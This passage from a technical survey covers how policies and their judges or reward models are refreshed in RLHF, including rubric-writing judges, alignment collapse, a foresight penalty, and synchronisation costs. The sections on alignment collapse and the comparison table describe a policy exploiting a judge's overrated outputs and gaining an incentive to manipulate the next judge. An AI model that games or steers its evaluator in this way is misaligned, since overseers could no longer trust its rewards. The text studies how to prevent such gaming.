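This reward doesn't depend on which responses are better. Replacing the criterion "gives a correct example" with "does not give a correct example" would leave it unchanged. The researchers therefore add an outside dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt. The writer sees only the policy's responses when it writes the criteria. The verifier applies these criteria to the ranked responses, and the writer gets a higher reward if the scores match the ranking. After the writer is updated, it stays fixed while the policy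 trains on its criteria.

The policy's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 38.5% to 67.1%. It reached 58.5% with criteria that a 235-billion-parameter model wrote from the prompts alone. A 70-billion-parameter reward model lowered the win rate to 35.2%, even though it ranked responses more accurately than the trained writer and its verifier on four of six judging tests. A judge that does well on a fixed test may still be poor at telling the current policy's responses apart.

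The researchers also tested whether the writer needs updating as the policy changes. After one round of training, they trained the policy further with either the old writer or one updated on the policy's new responses. The updated writer gave better results on all four writing and conversation benchmarks, but it had also received more training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of newer responses. A separate test of the writers isolated that benefit by comparing the same further training on responses from the new policy and the original one. Training on the new policy's responses improved the writer more, while training on the original policy's responses could make it worse.

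The ranked responses mattered less than the method's logic suggests. Average accuracy across the six judging tests was 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the ranked responses, and 52.7% without the reward for separating responses. But the policy stayed fixed in this comparison. Without the ranked responses as an anchor, errors might build up over many rounds of training the policy and the writer against each other.

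The policy still influences the judge through the responses that the writer sees. If all eight responses have the same flaw, a criterion that tests for it has $v = 0$ and receives no reward for distinguishing them. The writer gets a reward for mentioning the flaw only if the ranked responses differ in that respect.

Tencent now uses a model trained with *DynamicRubric* to answer questions in WeChat Search, which receives tens of millions of them a day. Tencent reports that in an online test the model increased searches and time spent, but doesn't publish the size of the gains.

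### Refreshing the criteria only when they stop working

When policy and judge updates alternate on a fixed schedule, the judge can be updated too early or too late. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, first trained Qwen3-8B with a fixed schedule. After 1,000 steps, every response received the same reward in 44% of the response groups, up from about 30% earlier in training. The average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 over the second half of the run.

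The RACE method checks why responses in a group received similar rewards. If the responses are nearly the same, it leaves the group out, since no judge could usefully separate them. If the responses differ but their scores don't, it attributes the similar scores to the criteria and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a training pair for the criteria writer. The policy trains only on the remaining groups.

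The system switches to training the writer when too many groups have high and nearly identical rewards, and switches back when the writer stops improving. A new set of criteria is rewarded for widening the gap between the two saved responses. The reward is the new gap divided by the old gap or 0.05, whichever is larger, and is limited to between $-1$ and $+1$. If the old gap was 0.02, criteria that give a gap of 0.04 earn 0.8 if they keep the responses in the same order and $-0.8$ if they reverse it.

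The code saves a pair because the old criteria gave the two responses nearly equal scores, yet it uses those same criteria to choose the better one. If they favored the worse response by 0.02, the writer is trained to make the error larger. If the scores were exactly equal, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule picks the winner. RACE has no ranked responses or other outside labels to correct such mistakes.

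Its judge is also only partly separate from the policy. The policy and the criteria writer share all their weights, and only the small model that applies the criteria, Qwen3-1.7B, stays frozen. Training the policy can therefore change the criteria written for a given prompt, even between writer updates.

After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the earlier fixed-schedule method and 71.0 for fixed criteria from GPT-4.1. More than half of RACE's lead over the earlier method came from two benchmarks, BBH and PopQA. When Chen and colleagues kept the sorting of groups but returned to a fixed schedule, the average fell to 71.3, which suggests that the timing of updates matters. The share of groups with identical rewards stayed near 24% late in training.

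| Method | New information for the judge | What changes in the judge | Remaining dependence on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting old labels | Current probabilities of old responses | Whole reward model | The policy's probabilities set the weights |
| Iterated RLHF | New labels on current responses | Whole reward model | The policy chooses the outputs to label |
| R2M | Hidden states and the judge's own labels | Attention and scoring layers | The policy's weights affect every score |
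| *DynamicRubric* | Current responses and a ranked dataset | Criteria writer | The policy's responses shape the criteria |
| RACE | Saved pairs in the order of their old scores | Criteria writer, which is also the policy | Policy updates change the criteria |

### How refitting can reinforce an error

If developers refit a judge on the policy's outputs, the policy affects what the next judge learns. In the length example, a reward model fitted to the policy that writes many long answers has $k = -1.05$ and rewards short answers. Training on this reward would make the answers shorter, and the next refit could turn $k$ positive again. The policy and the reward model could swing back and forth without settling on medium answers.

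Pooling equal numbers of comparisons from both versions of the policy would stop the swing. The longer answer would win half of them, so $k$ would be zero and length would not affect the judge's scores. But the judge would still need at least one more parameter to score medium-length answers highest.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this feedback mathematically. Let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the judge's parameters after refitting on outputs from the policy with parameters $\theta$. The policy's objective is then $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$, and the chain rule gives

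$$\nabla F = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{usual update}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi J}_{\text{steering term}}$$

Ordinary training uses only the usual update, which treats the judge as fixed. It leaves out the steering term, which accounts for how a change in the policy will change the next judge. The steering term resembles the judge term for shared weights, but here the policy affects the judge through the judge's training data.

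Gauthier and colleagues show that including the steering term is equivalent to giving each response the reward

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\, I(x,y) \rangle$$

The vector $I(x,y)$ is the response's influence, the direction in which the judge's parameters would move if the refit gave this response slightly more weight. $\bar g$ is the direction that most increases the judge's average score for the policy's outputs. Their dot product therefore estimates how much producing this response more often would raise or lower the policy's rewards after the next refit.

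They use the term *alignment collapse* for what can happen when training does not account for this effect. The policy finds outputs that the judge overrates and produces more of them. These outputs then dominate the data for the next refit, and the new judge may keep or even strengthen the error.

**The penalty.** Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an estimate of the steering term to the reward. An exact calculation would need the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every judge parameter, which is impractical for a large network. The researchers instead estimate how training the judge on a response would change the score of that same response. If the judge learns by minimising squared error, the correction is

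$$-\gamma\,\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\|^2$$

where $U$ is the response's true quality and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the judge gives response $a$ a score of 0.9, although its true quality is 0.4, and gives $b$ a score of 0.7, although its true quality is 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.3$ and a squared gradient of 2 for both, the corrected rewards are $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$ and $0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76$, so the policy now favours $b$.

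The approximation also changes what the term rewards. The approximate term always lowers an overrated score and raises an underrated one. The exact term also counts how a response affects the scores of the policy's other outputs, so it can reward a response that makes the next judge give higher scores overall. A policy that fully accounted for its effect on the judge would therefore have an incentive to manipulate it. The exact term need not make such a policy self-correcting, although Gauthier and colleagues describe it as naturally so.

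In practice, nobody knows $U$ for every response. The researchers therefore also tried a version that estimates the judge's error from its last refit. If the refit lowered a response's score from 0.9 to 0.7, the judge was probably overrating it, and the correction is proportional to $-0.2$. For judges that learn from comparisons, the researchers use the change in the gap between two responses' scores.

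In a simulation with a known best output, ordinary training moved the policy towards that output and then away from it, while training with the penalty brought the policy to it. This version of the penalty used the true quality, which was known in the simulation.

One language-model experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 iterations. In each iteration, the policy wrote eight responses, the judge chose the best, and the policy learned to imitate it. The judge was DeBERTa, a smaller network, and only its final layer was trained. A frozen Llama model provided the preference labels in place of people. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA.

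| Comparison with ordinary iterated training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty using the frozen Llama's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Penalty estimated from the judge's last refit | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The larger gain is hard to attribute to foresight alone, because that version consulted the frozen Llama when choosing among the eight responses and so had outside evidence about each candidate that ordinary training lacked. The other version is a fairer comparison, but it led by only 41 questions. The reported one-sided $p$-value is 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The comparison also covers only final answers, so it doesn't show that ordinary training had collapsed in the way the theory describes.

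Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that refitting does more good than harm when the labels are accurate, since their policies improved over four rounds without any such penalty. Pooling labels and restarting the policy each round may have helped by weakening the feedback. The runs that continued from the latest policy, which were closer to the situation Gauthier and colleagues analyse, failed to recover.

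Gauthier and colleagues also found in small simulations that collapse was especially likely when the judge had too few parameters to represent true quality. Giving the judge more parameters could substantially improve ordinary iterated training, even without a penalty for steering the judge.

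## What synchronisation costs in memory, time and labels

Developers use "synchronisation" for two operations. One is copying the policy's new weights into the judge, which takes memory and network time. The other is refitting a preference model to the policy's new outputs, which also takes labels, a training run and a test of the result.

Copying makes a judge current, but it doesn't make it accurate. The copy also carries over any errors the policy has learned.

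### How long copying takes

Suppose the policy and its judge each have 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. The judge's weights then take up 140 GB, and a network link that carries 50 GB a second transfers them in 2.8 seconds. The table extends this to a run of 1,000 updates and to training that changes only an adapter with 1% as many parameters as the model.

| What the code copies | Size | One copy | Copy after every update | Copy every 50 updates |
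|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 140 GB | 2.8 seconds | 47 minutes | 56 seconds |
| 1% adapter | 1.4 GB | 0.03 seconds | 28 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

If each update takes a minute, the run lasts nearly 17 hours, and copying all the weights after every update adds about 5% to that. Saving transfer time is therefore a weak reason to refresh a judge rarely. Consistent scoring is a better reason, and it is why Fan and colleagues refreshed their judge only every 200 steps.

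A shared judge may need no extra transfer, because it can run on the same copy of the weights that generates the policy's responses. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) explains that large systems typically separate the software that trains the policy from the software that generates its responses, so they already have to send the new weights across. A judge with older weights needs its own 140 GB, unless the two versions differ only in their adapters. In that case, one base model can serve both, and the older adapter adds 1.4 GB.

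### Checking the estimate against real systems

The assumed speed is realistic for a large cluster. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a communication library that reaches 400 gigabits (50 GB) a second per GPU. At that speed, a single network card would still need 20 seconds to send a trillion parameters at 8 bits each. Many systems are limited to the speed of a single card because they gather the weights on one GPU before broadcasting them. The paper puts the transfer times of earlier systems at 10 to 100 seconds.

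Their own system sent Kimi K2's trillion parameters from 256 training GPUs directly to 128 inference GPUs in 1.2 seconds. Preparation took most of that time. Reassembling weights that were split across GPUs took 0.52 seconds, and waiting for other GPUs took 0.36 seconds. The system sends some weights over the network while it prepares others, so the transfer added only about 0.04 seconds to the total.

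*Laminar* (2025) also overlaps transfer with other work. Its trainer sends the weights to relay machines, which distribute them while training continues. The trainer pauses for 0.64 seconds with a 32-billion-parameter model and 1.40 seconds with a 72-billion-parameter one. The longer pause is half the time assumed in the budget for a model of nearly the same size.

The budget underestimates the copying time for small models. A model with 1.7 billion parameters occupies 3.4 GB and should take 0.07 seconds to copy, but *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 1.2 seconds. Fixed overheads presumably account for most of the difference. Even so, 40 such copies would add only about 1% to a 4,500-second run.

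A slow network has a much larger effect on synchronisation time. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) describes a trainer that sends a 139.5 MB adapter over a shared link of one gigabit a second to eight workers, the programs that generate responses. The eight transfers take about 9 seconds of each 24.6-second update. Sending 140 GB over the same link would take nearly 19 minutes per worker. The adapter is about 4% of the size of its model at 16 bits, so the budget's 1% is somewhat low. Even so, sending 4% of 140 GB would take only 0.11 seconds at 50 GB a second.

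Teams with slower set-ups often copy the weights less frequently. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) copied them every eight gradient steps because copying after each step took too long.

Another option is to send only the weights that have changed. *SparseRL-Sync* reports that this makes the transfer 32 to 54 times smaller, or up to about 100 times with compression, and the recipient still ends up with exactly the same weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the saving to rounding. The trainer keeps precise weights, but the inference software uses a 16-bit format in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. An update that moves the precise value by 0.000001 therefore usually leaves the 16-bit value unchanged.

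For the 70-billion-parameter judge, these savings would reduce a copy to between 1.4 and 4.4 GB. The reduction would be smaller for a judge refreshed every 50 updates, since more weights would have changed by then. Detecting the changes can also take memory. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) reports that several such systems keep a copy of the previous weights for comparison, and describes a system that avoids this.

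### Judging takes longer than copying

The judge has to score every response, however rarely its weights change. Suppose each update uses 512 prompts with eight responses each, and the judge checks five criteria with three votes on each. That requires $512 \times 8 \times 5 \times 3 = 61{,}440$ judge calls per update, or 61 million over the run. Using eight votes per criterion, as in the repaired *Soft-SVeRL* judge, would raise this to 163,840 calls per update.

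A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. If each call covers 1,000 tokens, judging one batch requires about $8.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations. On 128 GPUs that each sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, this takes 168 seconds, which is sixty times as long as copying the judge's weights.

The inference software can avoid much of this work, because all 15 calls about a response start with the same text. If it caches its calculations for that text and reuses them, the 168 seconds fall to about 11, plus the time to read the criteria and write the verdicts. The cached calculations are valid only for the weights that produced them, so the system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) clears its cache whenever new weights arrive.

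A conventional reward model needs only one pass per response, or 4,096 per update. It also outputs a number directly, whereas a judge that explains its verdict has to generate the explanation one token at a time. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) describe this token-by-token generation as the main bottleneck when the policy produces its responses. A judge that writes long explanations would have the same problem.

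### What a refit costs

Refitting the judge on 10,000 new comparisons takes little computation. At 1,000 tokens per response and about six operations per parameter per token, one pass takes six GPU-hours, the same as judging a single batch without the cache. Memory is a bigger obstacle. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages, which comes to 1.1 TB for this judge. An 8-billion-parameter judge would need 128 GB.

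Human labels cost far more than the computation. *The Economics of Alignment*, an undated blog post, estimates that human labels cost $0.30 to $0.67 per pair, or $3,000 to $6,700 for 10,000 pairs. AfterQuery, a company that sells training data, cites estimates of several dollars for a high-quality comparison. At $5 each, 10,000 comparisons would cost $50,000.

Much of this range probably comes from differences in how carefully people read. If a comparison takes three minutes, 10,000 of them take 500 hours. At the blog post's prices, people would then earn $6 to $13 an hour, which is plausible for simple judgements but not for checking a legal or medical answer.

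Refitting on human labels every 50 updates would take 20 rounds and 200,000 comparisons, and would cost $60,000 to $1 million. Copying the policy's weights at the same interval takes 56 seconds in total. The delay is an even bigger problem than the price, because the run lasts less than a day and a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches. Human labels therefore suit refits between training runs much better than refits within one.

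Lambert adds that developers may have to book specialists in mathematics or coding weeks ahead, and that they discard more of the early batches than of later ones because of quality problems. They hope the data will have improved the model by the fourth or fifth week. If it hasn't, they may have to spend the last weeks of the contract collecting comparisons of outputs from a model they don't trust.

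Labels from another AI model are cheaper and faster to get than human labels. In *Batched Prompting for Efficient GPT-4 Annotation*, Rosset, Cheng and Mitra put the cost of labelling responses to 600,000 prompts with GPT-4 at $34,000, or about $570 per 10,000 prompts. GPT-4 is an old model, so its prices are a poor guide to current ones.

The saving changes the kind of error in the labels. The publisher Manning's summary of a chapter of Lambert's book describes human labels as noisy with little bias, and AI labels as having little noise but more bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias, so a judge fitted to a million AI labels can still reproduce the labelling model's mistakes.

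Developers also need to check that the new judge is better than the old one. If they hold back 1,000 of the 10,000 comparisons and the judge gets 75% right, the standard error is 1.4 points, so an apparent improvement of two points could easily be chance. The held-back comparisons should come from the policy's latest outputs, since a test on older outputs would have missed the decline of Chen and Pan's frozen judge.

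The table compares the three kinds of judge under the assumptions above.

| | Shared judge | Copied judge | Separately fitted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra memory | No second set of weights | 140 GB, or 1.4 GB for an adapter | 140 GB, rising to 1.1 TB during a refit |
| Transfer | None beyond what the policy already needs | 2.8 seconds per refresh | 2.8 seconds per refit |
| Inference per update | 61,440 prompted calls | 61,440 prompted calls | 4,096 passes for a conventional reward model |
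| New labels | None | None | 10,000 per refit, at $3,000 to $50,000 |
| Remaining risk | Any update can change the scores | The policy exploits the judge between copies, and each copy can bring in the policy's errors | The judge becomes stale between refits and learns any bias in the labels |

The two judges that use fewer resources need no new labels only because their design doesn't check them against outside evidence. A developer who wants to know whether they are still accurate has to collect some labels anyway.

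### When the responses are out of date

In *synchronous* training, every update waits for the slowest response in the batch. If most responses take 30 seconds and one takes three minutes, much of the hardware sits idle for two and a half minutes. Scoring the finished responses uses some of that time. *Asynchronous* training removes the wait because the inference GPUs keep generating while the trainer updates the policy. The trainer then uses responses from older versions of the policy, and a long response may contain text from several versions.

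Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measure a response's age in policy updates. They divide it into the lag that builds up during writing and the lag that builds up while the finished response waits for the trainer:

$$\text{age} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c - v_t)}_{\text{writing}} + \underbrace{(j - c)}_{\text{waiting}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $v_t$ is the policy version that wrote token $t$, $c$ is the trainer's version when the response is complete, and $j$ is its version when it uses the response. Suppose version 10 writes 60% of a response and version 11 writes the rest, and the trainer is at version 12 when the response is complete and at version 15 when it uses it. The writing lag is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6$ updates and the waiting lag is 3, so the response is 4.6 updates old.

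Researchers at ByteDance and two US universities found that training on older responses slowed early learning, especially when they allowed a lag of eight updates. Their method, PACE, discards some finished responses when too many are waiting. It tends to keep long responses if the newer policy still gives their text similar probabilities, because rejecting responses by age alone could remove the hardest problems. On mathematics problems, PACE matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time.

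Delay can also be nearly harmless. In *RLAX*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a system at Apple in which the trainer sends weights to a central server, the inference machines fetch every $j$-th version, and the trainer accepts responses up to $k$ versions old. When training QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on programming problems, they kept $j$ at 16 and raised $k$ from 16 to 32. The average update time fell from 75 seconds to 45, and the reward rose about as much per update as before. But high staleness slowed learning in a test with a 3-billion-parameter model and only ten samples.

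### When the judge is out of date

These experiments measure the effect of old responses but not of an old judge. In the RLAX programming runs, the reward came from running the code against test cases. A program that passed its tests at policy version 10 still passes them at version 26, so its label is as good as before.

Importance weights, which Ackermann and colleagues used for old comparisons, can partly correct for old responses. If the current policy is 1.5 times as likely to write a response as the version that wrote it, the response counts 1.5 times as much. But if an outdated judge wrongly approved the response, the wrong label also counts 1.5 times as much. A better judge has to score the response again to fix the label.

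Asynchronous training can also mix judge versions within a group of responses. Suppose eight responses to a prompt are equally good, and the judge's weights change after it has scored four of them. If the new weights raise every score by 0.3, GRPO's standardisation gives the first four responses an advantage of $-1$ and the last four $+1$. A shift of only 0.01 would produce the same advantages, so the policy learns strongly from even a small difference created by the weight change.

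The remedy is to record which version of the judge produced each score and to score the whole group with a single version. RLAX already tags each response with the policy version that generated it, and the same tagging would work for labels.

Even the same version of a model can give slightly different results in different software. Zhou and colleagues found that training and inference programs with identical weights gave the same text different probabilities because they added numbers in a different order and rounded differently. If a judge model rates two responses almost equally, its verdict could therefore change from one program to the other. The Apple researchers reduced the mismatch for the policy by recalculating its probabilities with matched operations, which lowered overall speed by less than 10%.

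Copying weights can also help for reasons unrelated to judging. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) periodically copied the policy into the reference model that limits how far the policy can move. This raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 32.96 with a fixed reference to 46.58. Exact checks supplied the rewards throughout, so the gain did not come from better judging. SELF-JUDGE uses one frozen copy as both judge and reference. If its developers refreshed that copy and the policy improved, they would need a run that refreshed only the reference to know whether the labels had improved.
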